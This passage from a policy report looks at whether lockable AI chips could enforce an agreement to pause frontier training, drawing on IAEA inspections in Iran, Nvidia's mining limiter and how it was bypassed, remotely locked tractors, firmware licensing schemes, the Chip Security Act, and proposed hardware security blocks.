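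In its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA said it could not provide information on Iran's current stock of centrifuges or on whether Iran was still making them. It also could not locate Iran's enriched uranium, which before the 2025 attacks had included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade.

Iran declared one enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

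The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, so Iran's capacity to enrich uranium is probably much smaller than before. But the attacks also ended the inspections that could have shown how much remained. If Iran had put every spare centrifuge back in Hall B and stopped making new ones, other governments would have had no reliable way to confirm it.

### Concrete at Arak

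Iran was also building a reactor at Arak that could have made enough plutonium for up to two weapons a year. Under the 2015 deal, Iran removed the calandria, the large vessel at the reactor's centre with channels for the fuel, and filled its openings with concrete. The IAEA verified that the vessel could not be used for a future nuclear purpose. Iran also altered its fuel production line so that it could not make fuel for the original design.

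In November 2020, when Iran had already broken many of the deal's enrichment limits, the IAEA (2020) reported that the country had not resumed building the Arak reactor to its original design. The reactor was still under construction and held no nuclear material when Israel bombed it in June 2025, nearly nine and a half years after the IAEA confirmed the vessel's removal. At Natanz, by contrast, technicians began reinstalling stored centrifuges within three weeks of Iran giving notice.

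The reactor could not run without its vessel, a single, specially made component. Iran would have had to make or buy another and install it, then produce fuel and run the reactor for months before the fuel contained enough plutonium. Iran also lacked a plant to extract the plutonium. It could refit its centrifuge cascades one at a time, however, and enrich more uranium with each.

The concrete explains only part of the difference. Iran had less reason to restore the old reactor at Arak because the deal allowed it to build a redesigned one there with foreign help. Enrichment also gave it a faster way to put pressure on the other governments. In January 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes like those it had filled with concrete. The tubes alone would not have made a working vessel, but his remark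 shows that verifying that a part was destroyed does not rule out a hidden duplicate.

North Korea destroyed the cooling tower at Yongbyon but still restarted the reactor, because river water could cool it instead. Destroying a part causes a long delay only if the host can neither replace it quickly nor run the machine without it.

Inspectors also have less to do when equipment is destroyed. Once they had seen the concrete in the Arak vessel, they did not have to guard the vessel, and losing access later did not make it usable again. The centrifuges in Hall B needed constant monitoring because they still worked. AI chips that governments kept for later use would need the same kind of monitoring, and inspectors would also have to check for new chips made or bought elsewhere.

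## Locks on sold machines: Nvidia graphics cards and stolen John Deere tractors

Inspectors do not check on the buyers of ordinary commercial products, so a manufacturer that wants to restrict what customers do with a machine has to rely on a lock inside it. In 2021 Nvidia began selling graphics cards that ran slowly when used to mine cryptocurrency. Within about fifteen months, outsiders had removed most or all of that limit. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machines from a dealer in occupied Ukraine, but a remote lock reportedly kept the troops from starting the harvesters.

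### A limit on one kind of work

Graphics cards were scarce in early 2021, partly because people were buying them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners earned coins by using the cards to calculate huge numbers of hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints of data. A card's hash rate, the number of hashes it could calculate each second, determined how much it earned.

On 18 February 2021 Nvidia announced that its next card for video games, the GeForce RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. The driver, the program that lets a computer use the card, would slow the card when it detected features of the Ethereum algorithm, according to *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). Nvidia also introduced a separate line of processors for miners.

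The limit relied on the same kind of checks as a full code lock, though it only slowed one task and Nvidia offered customers no code to lift it. Nvidia digitally signed its drivers and firmware so that a card would not work with altered versions. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company said before the launch that owners could not remove the limit because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware.

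Ethereum mining was also easy to detect because it consisted almost entirely of fetching data from random places in memory, which looks very different from a game or most other computing. There might be no such clear signal for enforcing an agreement that allowed only some AI work on a chip.

### The driver that Nvidia signed by mistake

Less than three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia released a driver that removed the card's mining limit. The driver was a preview for developers and people testing early releases of Windows. Two technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that the card now mined at full speed. Notebookcheck put the speed at 45 to 50 million hashes a second, compared with 25 million under the limit. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

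Nvidia withdrew the driver too late. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that the cards accepted the driver because its signature was genuine. The driver had no expiry date, and too many people had copies for Nvidia to stop them from sharing it. The damage was limited because large mining companies mostly used Linux instead of Windows and some of the driver's other checks still worked.

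Insiders caused this failure by mistake. The signature check worked, but it could not distinguish a deliberate release from an accidental one. An authority that signed software for AI chips would face the same danger. It could reduce the harm by requiring several people to approve each release, and by making test software work only on a few named chips and only until a set date.

Nvidia applied its fix only to new cards. In May 2021 it began shipping revised RTX 3060s and extended the limit to three more powerful models. The firmware on these models required a recent driver, so owners could not go back to older drivers that lacked the limit, according to Smith's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (2021). Nvidia labelled the three models "Lite Hash Rate" and said the change did not affect cards customers already owned, according to Wuebbling's *A Further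 Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Its most expensive gaming card, the RTX 3090, never had the limit because at $1,500 it appealed less to miners.

By the quarter that ended in October 2021, nearly all desktop gaming cards of that generation left the factory with the limit, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* (2021). Dow (2021), of the market analysts Jon Peddie Research, counted 12.7 million graphics boards shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2021, 78.2% of them Nvidia's. That is about 10 million Nvidia boards. Some belonged to other product lines, but the limit must have been on millions of cards.

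### How others removed the limit

Outsiders first partly bypassed the limit in August 2021, when an update to the mining program NBMiner raised the limited cards from 50% of their full mining speed to between 68% and 70%, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021).

In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems. PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* reported that the group claimed to have taken at least a terabyte of data, including schematics and drivers, and threatened to sell or publish files unless Nvidia removed the mining limit. The group also seemed to be selling its own bypass, but the magazine could not confirm this. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, Nvidia dated the incident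 to 23 February and acknowledged that the intruder had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information.

The Star's *Teen who leaked 'Grand Theft Auto VI' as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023) attributes the Lapsus$ break-in at Nvidia to two teenagers. An English court sentenced both on 21 December 2023 for a series of attacks on companies, according to the City of London Police. The younger, aged 17, received a youth rehabilitation order, and the other, who was 18 and unfit to stand trial, received a hospital order with no time limit. If teenagers could reach a chip designer's internal files, a government that wanted to unlock AI chips might find the designer's network an easier target than the chips.

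On 7 May 2022, about ten weeks after the theft, the mining software company NiceHash announced that its program could completely unlock some of the cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). The Polish site Benchmark.pl confirmed the result on an RTX 3080 Ti, which reached 117 million hashes a second, compared with 85 to 88 million before. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported that some owners of other models saw no improvement, and that Lapsus$ had apparently never released its own bypass. None of these reports connects the stolen files to NiceHash's program, so the timing may be a coincidence.

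Two cards introduced in 2022 had a revised version of the limit, but it did not last much longer. Later in May, NiceHash announced that it had restored 90% of the cards' speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. By 19 May, outsiders had partly or fully overcome all three versions, as Harmer (2022) reported in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*.

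Nvidia dropped the limit in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining. A new driver removed it, although the release notes did not mention the change, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). In a test for PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, an RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes a second. Because Nvidia held the key, restoring the card's mining speed took no longer than installing a driver.

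The limit may still have succeeded commercially. Nvidia wanted to make its gaming cards less attractive to miners during a boom, and a delay of several months could help with that even if the lock later failed. It is hard to say whether it did. Nvidia told investors that it could not see how much mining affected demand. Its special mining processors brought in $105 million in the quarter to October 2021, about 3% of its gaming revenue, so miners had not moved to them in large numbers.

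### The machines from Melitopol

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, a city in southern Ukraine, in early March 2022. Over the next few weeks, troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer, according to a CNN report by Fylyppov and Lister, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. The combine harvesters cost $300,000 each. Some of the machines went to a nearby village, and others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where GPS last located them in the village of Zakhan Yurt. The thieves could not start the harvesters there because someone had locked them remotely.

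The theft is fairly well supported. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* describes a video of tractors and combines on flatbed trailers. The evidence for the lock is thinner. CNN relied on one contact in Melitopol, whom it did not name for safety reasons. Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, asked major manufacturers about the stolen equipment and had received no answer when the article appeared on 2 May. Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were also stolen, provided some separate support. According to DW, it commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines had a remote lock. These accounts do not establish who sent the command or how many of the 27 machines it disabled.

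It is also unclear whether the lock held. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it, and that they could still sell the harvesters for parts. DW reported that some experts thought someone could hack the software. No confirmed account shows that the consultants succeeded or gave up. The reports came out within weeks of the theft, so at most they show that the lock worked for a short time against people who had not expected it.

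DW adds that some American farmers have used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around the company's repair restrictions. Outsiders can therefore alter some of the company's software, but an anti-theft lock may be much harder to defeat than a repair restriction. Critics in the repair dispute also share Pakistan's worry about American locks, arguing that a manufacturer that can disable stolen machines could disable a paying customer's machine for any reason.

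### Why the results differed

There is more evidence about the graphics cards than the farm machines, because thousands of card owners could measure the mining limit for twenty months, while the farm machines disappeared from view almost immediately. Even so, the cases differ in ways that would matter for AI chips.

| | Graphics cards with the limit | Machines from Melitopol | AI chips held by a state |
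|---|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | Millions | 27 | Possibly hundreds of thousands or more |
| People trying to undo the lock | Miners and mining software companies | Thieves, perhaps with consultants | Government laboratories and chip engineers |
| Reach of one discovery | Many cards with the same version of the limit | Unknown | Every chip with the same flaw, if software alone can exploit it |
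| Need for a connection | None | To receive the command to lock | Depends on the design |

Miners had a strong reason to keep trying to remove the limit. Smith estimated in March 2021 that an RTX 3060 without it could make about $5 a day. If the limit took away half of that, a program that removed it from 100,000 cards would be worth $250,000 a day to their owners. The Melitopol thieves could make a one-time gain of at most $5 million from the machinery, and could get part of that by selling it for parts. Selling its chips for scrap would not help a state that wanted to train a frontier model.

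The number of cards also did little to protect them, because cards of the same type share the same design and software. Once one skilled team finds a flaw and writes a program that exploits it, owners with no special knowledge can download the program. If a technician had to spend an hour on each device instead, a team of 100 would need 1,000 hours each, or about six months of full-time work, to unlock 100,000 devices. With software, the team could unlock them all in little more than the time it takes to install. An attacker would have to open nuclear weapons one at a time to bypass the permissive action links buried inside them, and some designers of future AI chips hope to force similar work by putting many independent locks in each chip.

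Using different versions of a lock can limit how far a bypass spreads, as the mixed results on Nvidia's cards suggest. But the newest version lasted only weeks before NiceHash undid most of it. Tying each licence to a single chip would not help if all the chips had the same flaw in the firmware that checks the licence.

A harvester with a remote lock keeps working until it receives the command to stop, so it stays usable if it is out of contact. Nvidia's limit needed no message and applied from the first day, but Nvidia had no way to switch it back on after someone had removed it. A chip that needed regular licences would stop working if it were cut off from the authority and its current licence expired.

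The graphics cards resemble AI chips held by a state more closely than the tractors do. They came from the leading designer of AI chips, relied on signed firmware, and belonged to people who could experiment on them for as long as they liked. A state would have better engineers and equipment than the miners had. But Nvidia had to leave the cards fully usable for games, and miners could tell from the speed on the screen how well each attempt to undo the limit had worked. A lock that shut down a chip completely would give an attacker less feedback, and its designers could accept more inconvenience for the owner.

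The Melitopol machines are a better guide to what happens when a thief steals a few AI chips. The thieves were beyond the reach of the owner's police, as a state that openly breaks an agreement would be, but they had few machines and apparently no specialists at first.

A state that bypassed the locks would also have a reason to keep it secret. NiceHash announced its bypass to attract customers, and technology sites discovered Nvidia's faulty driver because they owned the cards and could test them. A government that had found a flaw in all its AI chips could leave them switched off until it needed them, and inspectors who tested the chips would find every lock still working.

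## Licences enforced by firmware on existing AI chips

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a manufacturer could put a code lock on accelerators it has already sold. The method is a simple version of "offline licensing", a scheme of renewable chip licences that CNAS and RAND had proposed a few months earlier. The chip needs no network connection because its owner can load the licences by hand.

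Petrie wanted to make smuggled chips useless and to let a regulator halt AI training in an emergency. An agreement to keep chips switched off could use the same lock, but the lock would have to work against governments as well as smugglers.

### How a chip spends a licence

Each chip stores four things:

- an identity number that is hard to change
- the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware
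- the number of the last licence it used
- a meter showing how many clock cycles it may still run

A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie chose to count cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the count roughly measures how long a chip has been in use. The count doesn't measure how much useful arithmetic the chip does, so the method suits a lock that turns chips on or off better than it suits a limit on the size of training runs.

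To apply for licences, the owner collects the chips' identity numbers and sends them to the regulator through a website or by email. The regulator can also ask where the chips are and what they are for. If it approves, it writes a small file for each chip containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, and signs the file with its secret key. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at roughly 1.75 billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six and a half days.

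The chip then goes through these steps:

1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence has its own identity number, a higher licence number than the last one it used, a sensible allowance and a valid signature.
3. It records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, it halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error message and refuses to compute.

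Suppose chip 4071 last used licence 17. It will accept licence 18 once, and then reject both 17 and 18. If the owner loads licence 20 first, the chip will no longer accept 18 or 19. The chip also loses any unused allowance when it loses power, so if the power failed on the first day of a week's licence, the owner would lose the other six days.

Petrie suggests the random-number check from the earlier example as a fallback for chips that have nowhere safe to record used licences. The check is more complicated because the chip needs a fresh reply every time it starts.

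To enforce a pause, the regulator would stop issuing licences. The chips would halt when their last licences ran out, which could take a long time if owners had saved some up. Petrie suggests the regulator demand proof that an owner has used its old licences before issuing more. Ending the pause would be quick, since a computer could sign files for 100,000 chips in minutes and the manufacturer could distribute them from its existing servers.

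### The features a chip needs

The chip must first verify the firmware's signature, as Nvidia's graphics cards already did, so that the owner cannot replace the program that checks licences. It also needs rollback protection, which prevents the owner from returning to an older version of the firmware, because chips sold before the lock existed came with genuinely signed firmware that has no lock. To block that firmware, the chip stores a minimum version number that can rise but never fall. The owner has to raise this number after installing the update, and until then can go back to the old firmware. Similarly, if the manufacturer releases a flawed version, any chip whose minimum is still low enough can run it indefinitely.

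Finally, the chip needs secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and cannot be rewritten by the owner. Without it, the owner could restore an old record and reuse a licence. One option is a set of tiny fuses that the chip can blow but cannot repair. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of these to spare. If it had 60 and blew one for each licence, every licence would have to last a month for the chip to work for five years. Longer licences would use fewer fuses, but the chip would also run for longer after the regulator decided to stop it.

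The evidence that the H100 has these features comes from Nvidia's product brief of March 2024. According to the brief, a security component checks the firmware before the chip starts, with "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Petrie infers that the chip must also have secure memory, because it has to store the minimum firmware version number somewhere. The inference is reasonable, but the brief does not specify how much of that memory is free. A manufacturer's description also does not show how well the features would resist a determined attacker.

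### A year to deploy

Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. Both new and previously sold chips could have the lock within a year, whereas a more secure lock built into the hardware would take two to four years. Petrie expected the work to be easier than developing Nvidia's 2021 mining limit, since the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of computing. The estimate is rough because the relevant chip details are not public.

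More than two and a half years later, no manufacturer appears to have released such firmware for an AI chip. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues, including Petrie, still described offline licensing as a future option for governments. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists offline licensing among several possible controls and warns that some of them "may require years of R&D to be implemented securely". This is compatible with Petrie's estimate, because that estimate was for a basic lock with known weaknesses.

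Even once the firmware is finished, someone would have to persuade owners to install it. Petrie suggests governments could require the update by law, or the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. These measures might work on a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but they would have little effect on a state that had obtained its chips illegally and expected no warranty.

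### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

In RAND's version of offline licensing, which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues published in January 2024, a chip without a licence drops to about 1% of its normal performance. Engineers can still test the chips and maintain the cluster, and a late licence does less damage than it would if the chips stopped completely.

However, 1% may be too much for an agreement on frontier training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 1% has the combined speed of 1,000 normal ones. If the slowed chips could still work together efficiently, the cluster would pass the 10^24 limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues in about 29 days instead of seven hours. At 0.1%, it would take nine and a half months. The fallback would therefore need to be much slower than 1%, or inspectors would have to watch what the slowed chips were doing.

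RAND cites Intel On Demand, a scheme for Xeon server processors, as its commercial precedent. Byrne explains in *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* that Intel builds several features into these processors but disables them in certain models, and that customers can pay to switch them on after purchase. Byrne compares this to BMW selling cars with heated seats that don't work until the driver pays for them.

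Intel On Demand shows that a large manufacturer can sell chips with functions that stay locked until it permits their use. It is much weaker evidence that such a lock would withstand a government's attempts to break it. An Intel customer has a useful processor even without the extra features, and would save only a fee by bypassing the lock. Intel also planned the scheme before it sold the processors, whereas Petrie's lock has to work on chips made without one.

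### Ways around the lock

Petrie goes through the ways an owner might evade the lock and proposes a defence for most of them.

| Way around the lock | Proposed defence |
|---|---|
| Running altered or older firmware | Signature check and minimum version number |
| Using a licence twice | Protected record of used licences |
| Using one licence on many chips | Identity number that is hard to change |
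| Saving licences for a pause | Proof of use before the regulator issues more |
| Interfering with the meter | Several meters, with the allowance cancelled if they disagree |
| Stealing the regulator's signing key | Several regulators must sign each licence |

The last defence protects the licences but not the firmware. Anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could produce firmware that doesn't check for a licence, and every chip would accept it as genuine. Petrie notes that an employee could also add a hidden way around the lock. One such insider could unlock every chip of that type, while a disloyal guard at a storage site could release only the parts kept there.

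Petrie wants auditors and researchers from outside the manufacturer to attack the design before anyone relies on it, because a manufacturer may care more about low costs and happy customers than about security. A reward scheme could then pay people who found flaws and reported them privately. Petrie suggests making the manufacturer pay the rewards, or relaxing export controls on the chips if nobody finds a serious flaw. Either would give the manufacturer a financial reason to build a strong lock.

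The main weakness Petrie admits is physical attack. Existing chips have no special protection against someone opening them and tampering with the hardware, and a firmware update cannot add any. Petrie argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and could be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

That reply is much stronger against a smuggler than against a state. Suppose that unlocking a chip takes a technician four hours and ruins one chip in five. To get 10,000 working chips, a state would have to open 12,500, which would take 50,000 hours of work. A team of 250 people working 40 hours a week would finish in five weeks, while a smuggler with two technicians would need more than a decade. The state's cluster could pass the 10^24 limit in about three days. These figures are invented, but they show that a state could have a large cluster within weeks even if the attack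 is slow and wasteful on each chip.

Security research since Petrie's paper gives some reason for caution. In 2025, academics showed that people with physical access and inexpensive equipment could defeat security features of some current server processors.

### How an inspector could check the firmware

An inspector could request an attestation from each chip, which is a signed report on the chip's state. The manufacturer gives every chip a secret key and keeps a list of the matching public keys. The chip signs a report of which firmware it is running, and the inspector checks the signature against the list. For offline licensing, the report would also need to include the minimum version number, since a chip running the right firmware could otherwise be returned to the old version later. Petrie was not sure that existing reports include this number but hoped that manufacturers could add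 it.

Attestation is already in commercial use. Intel says its On Demand processors can prove that the hardware is genuine and provide firmware measurements for checking. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that Nvidia launched a free service in May 2026 that monitors the health of its data-centre chips and checks their integrity. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about as many as a single frontier training cluster contains.

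Because attestation is automatic, an inspector could check every declared chip instead of a sample. But a chip can report only while it has power, so chips in a powered-down building would have to be switched on for the check. A valid report identifies the firmware but does not show that it is safe. A foreign government would want its own experts to read the program and confirm that it enforces the lock and that the manufacturer built the chips' firmware from it. Otherwise an American company could sign firmware with a hidden exception for American chips.

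An owner who had extracted a chip's secret key could forge its reports, so Petrie recommends surprise inspections to check for tampering and confirm that the chips are where they should be. If an owner had physically altered 1% of its chips, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. The inspector would still have to recognise the alteration, which is harder on existing chips because they lack tamper-evident packaging. Petrie suggests adding such packaging to chips sold in future.

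The licences could give inspectors some leverage. If chips were missing at an inspection, the regulator could stop issuing licences for them. CNAS (2024) proposes doing the same when an owner refuses a legally required check. Neither measure would help with undeclared chips that had never received the locked firmware, since they would keep working without a licence.

### What Nvidia and China have said

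Nvidia's 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects disabling chips remotely and states that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It argues that a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Nvidia's chips run medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI models, so a mistake or an attack could do widespread harm.

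In the post, Nvidia compares such controls to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA introduced in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read users' messages, and researchers soon found flaws in it. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts features such as remote wiping of a lost phone because they are optional software that the user controls.

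Some of this does not apply to Petrie's design. Owners would know about the lock, the regulator could not access a running chip, and governments could limit the lock to large data centres. But the argument about a single point of failure is sound. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could forge licences, and if the regulator's office stopped working, every licensed chip would eventually stop too. The key that signs Nvidia's firmware is already a similar weak point, and the company's mining limit showed that it was willing to restrict customers' cards when this suited its business. Petrie thought manufacturers might accept licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise rule out.

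China objected that American chips might already have such a switch. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, but a manufacturer's denial cannot settle the suspicion. Pakistan similarly feared that American nuclear locks might contain a hidden off-switch.

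Under an open agreement, China would know that the lock existed and could demand a say in issuing licences, but it would still depend on Nvidia, an American company, for the firmware. So it might prefer to remove the chips from their machines, which its own technicians could do without trusting Nvidia's software.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to becoming law in this area, would track chips without switching them off. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025 to prevent chips from being smuggled to China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing export controls.

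Under the act, exporters could meet the tracking requirement through inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A signal can reveal roughly where a chip is because no message travels faster than light. If a trusted server receives a chip's reply within two milliseconds of sending a request, the chip cannot be more than 300 kilometres away.

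Nvidia's trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out computing power) outside the United States to use its monitoring service. The service checks whether chips are at authorised sites partly by measuring how long messages take to reach them.

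*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal training, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require tracking on exported chips, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The department would have two years from the act's passage to assess stronger security mechanisms and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the act became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits. An owner who knew the date could move chips before the auditors arrived.

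The act was close to passing in early December 2026. Its supporters wanted to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing had denounced that plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the act and two other bills on chip exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan, and that Congress had not yet released the text. On the same day an advocate quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

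The act could still help a later agreement to keep chips switched off. The committee's version allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported from the United States. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because inspectors could use it to verify a treaty. It would list the exported chips that should have the locked firmware, but not the much larger number of chips that stay in the United States.

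## Locks built into the circuits of future AI chips

A firmware lock depends on one program to check licences, so anyone who gets past that program can use the whole chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025), Petrie proposed building thousands of separate locks into the circuits of future chips. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. An earlier design, which Petrie also worked on, places a single guard processor beside each chip in a sealed case. Nobody has yet built either design to the standard that an agreement between rival states would need.

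### A lock on every path

Petrie calls each lock a security block. It does one small job that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or steering data packets left or right. It works only while it has an allowance, a stored count of the operations it may still perform.

1. When the chip gets power, every block starts with an allowance of zero and generates its own nonce.
2. A controller elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces, and the owner sends them to the licensing authority.
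3. The authority signs a separate licence for each nonce, and the owner loads the licences onto the chip.
4. Each block checks the signature on its licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds the permitted number of operations to its allowance.
5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops doing its job until it receives another licence.

Suppose one block routes packets between two halves of a chip. Without a licence, the packets do not arrive and the chip's results are wrong, even if the owner has bypassed many other blocks. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to bypass every block, and in another that bypassing a majority would be enough. Either way, the attacker would have to bypass thousands of blocks on each chip.

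The controller needs no special protection, because an attacker who took it over could drop or scramble messages, but that would only leave the chip switched off. Each block has the authority's public key wired permanently into its circuit, so nobody can swap the key after manufacture. Because a public key is not secret, the block contains nothing worth extracting.

Petrie made the lock close by default because an authority has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

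### Room for 10,000 locks

The largest part of a block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. One published design for the random number generator uses only 70 transistors. Petrie rounds the total to 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Ansari (2026), whose *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough to include defences against electrical attacks. Even with five times as many, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2.5% of the chip, so space is unlikely to rule out the design. Fitting the blocks into a fast chip without slowing it may be harder, and Petrie suggests placing them where signals arrive earlier than needed.

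The nonces must not repeat, because an owner could reuse an old licence if a block generated the same number twice. A 128-bit nonce has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. To estimate how many licences the authority might issue in five years, Petrie multiplies the number of blocks per chip, the number of chips, the licences per day and the number of days:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 1,825 = 3.65 × 10^12

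The paper gives the result as 36 × 10^12, ten times too many for these inputs. That total fits 10,000 blocks per chip, the number Petrie uses elsewhere, so the first input, 1,000 blocks, is probably the error. With 10,000 blocks, the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is 3.65 × 10^13 divided by 3.4 × 10^38, or about 1 in 10^25, compared with about 1 in 10^26 for 1,000 blocks.

An attacker would get more than one try, because every block keeps generating nonces. The chance that any two of N random nonces match is roughly N² divided by twice the number of possible values. For all 3.65 × 10^13 nonces generated over the five years, the chance is about 1 in 500 billion.

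An attacker therefore can't expect to get a repeat by waiting, but might interfere with the generator so that it produces the same number again. Petrie suggests mixing several sources of randomness. Some blocks could also avoid random numbers by combining a fixed serial number with a counter. The counter would use antifuses, tiny connections that a high voltage makes permanently, and about 2,000 would cover daily licences for five years. However, the voltage comes from outside the block, so an attacker might cut it off.

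### One processor in a sealed case

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed the alternative, called FlexHEG, in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A separate guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the rest of the computer. All data and instructions pass through this processor, which blocks them if there is no valid licence.

The guarantee processor can also apply finer rules than a security block. For example, it could count the operations that go into an AI model and stop the work at an agreed total. An agreement could then let chips run existing models while preventing large training runs. Petrie's blocks cannot distinguish between jobs, although Petrie mentions that ability as a possible extension.

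All the protection depends on the case around the accelerator and its guard. A mesh of fine conductors runs through the walls, and sensors measure its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through. A battery keeps the sensors working when the machine is unplugged. If they detect an intrusion, the system wipes its secret keys and destroys the accelerator, much as later permissive action links disable a nuclear weapon. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list three ways to do this:

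- capacitors that send a damaging voltage through the chip
- antifuses spread through the chip that stop it working once set
- a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns intensely when a small current ignites it

Manufacturers have sold similar cases for decades to protect small processors that store cryptographic keys. Four current products, from IBM and Private Machines, have the US government's highest security rating. Nobody has publicly broken them, although researchers broke an older IBM model.

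AI chips are harder to enclose because they get much hotter. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape the case without leaving an opening for an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path, or a closed loop of liquid that passes heat through the wall of the case. A larger case around a whole rack would be easier to design, but one breach would expose dozens of chips, and technicians could not open the case to replace a broken chip.

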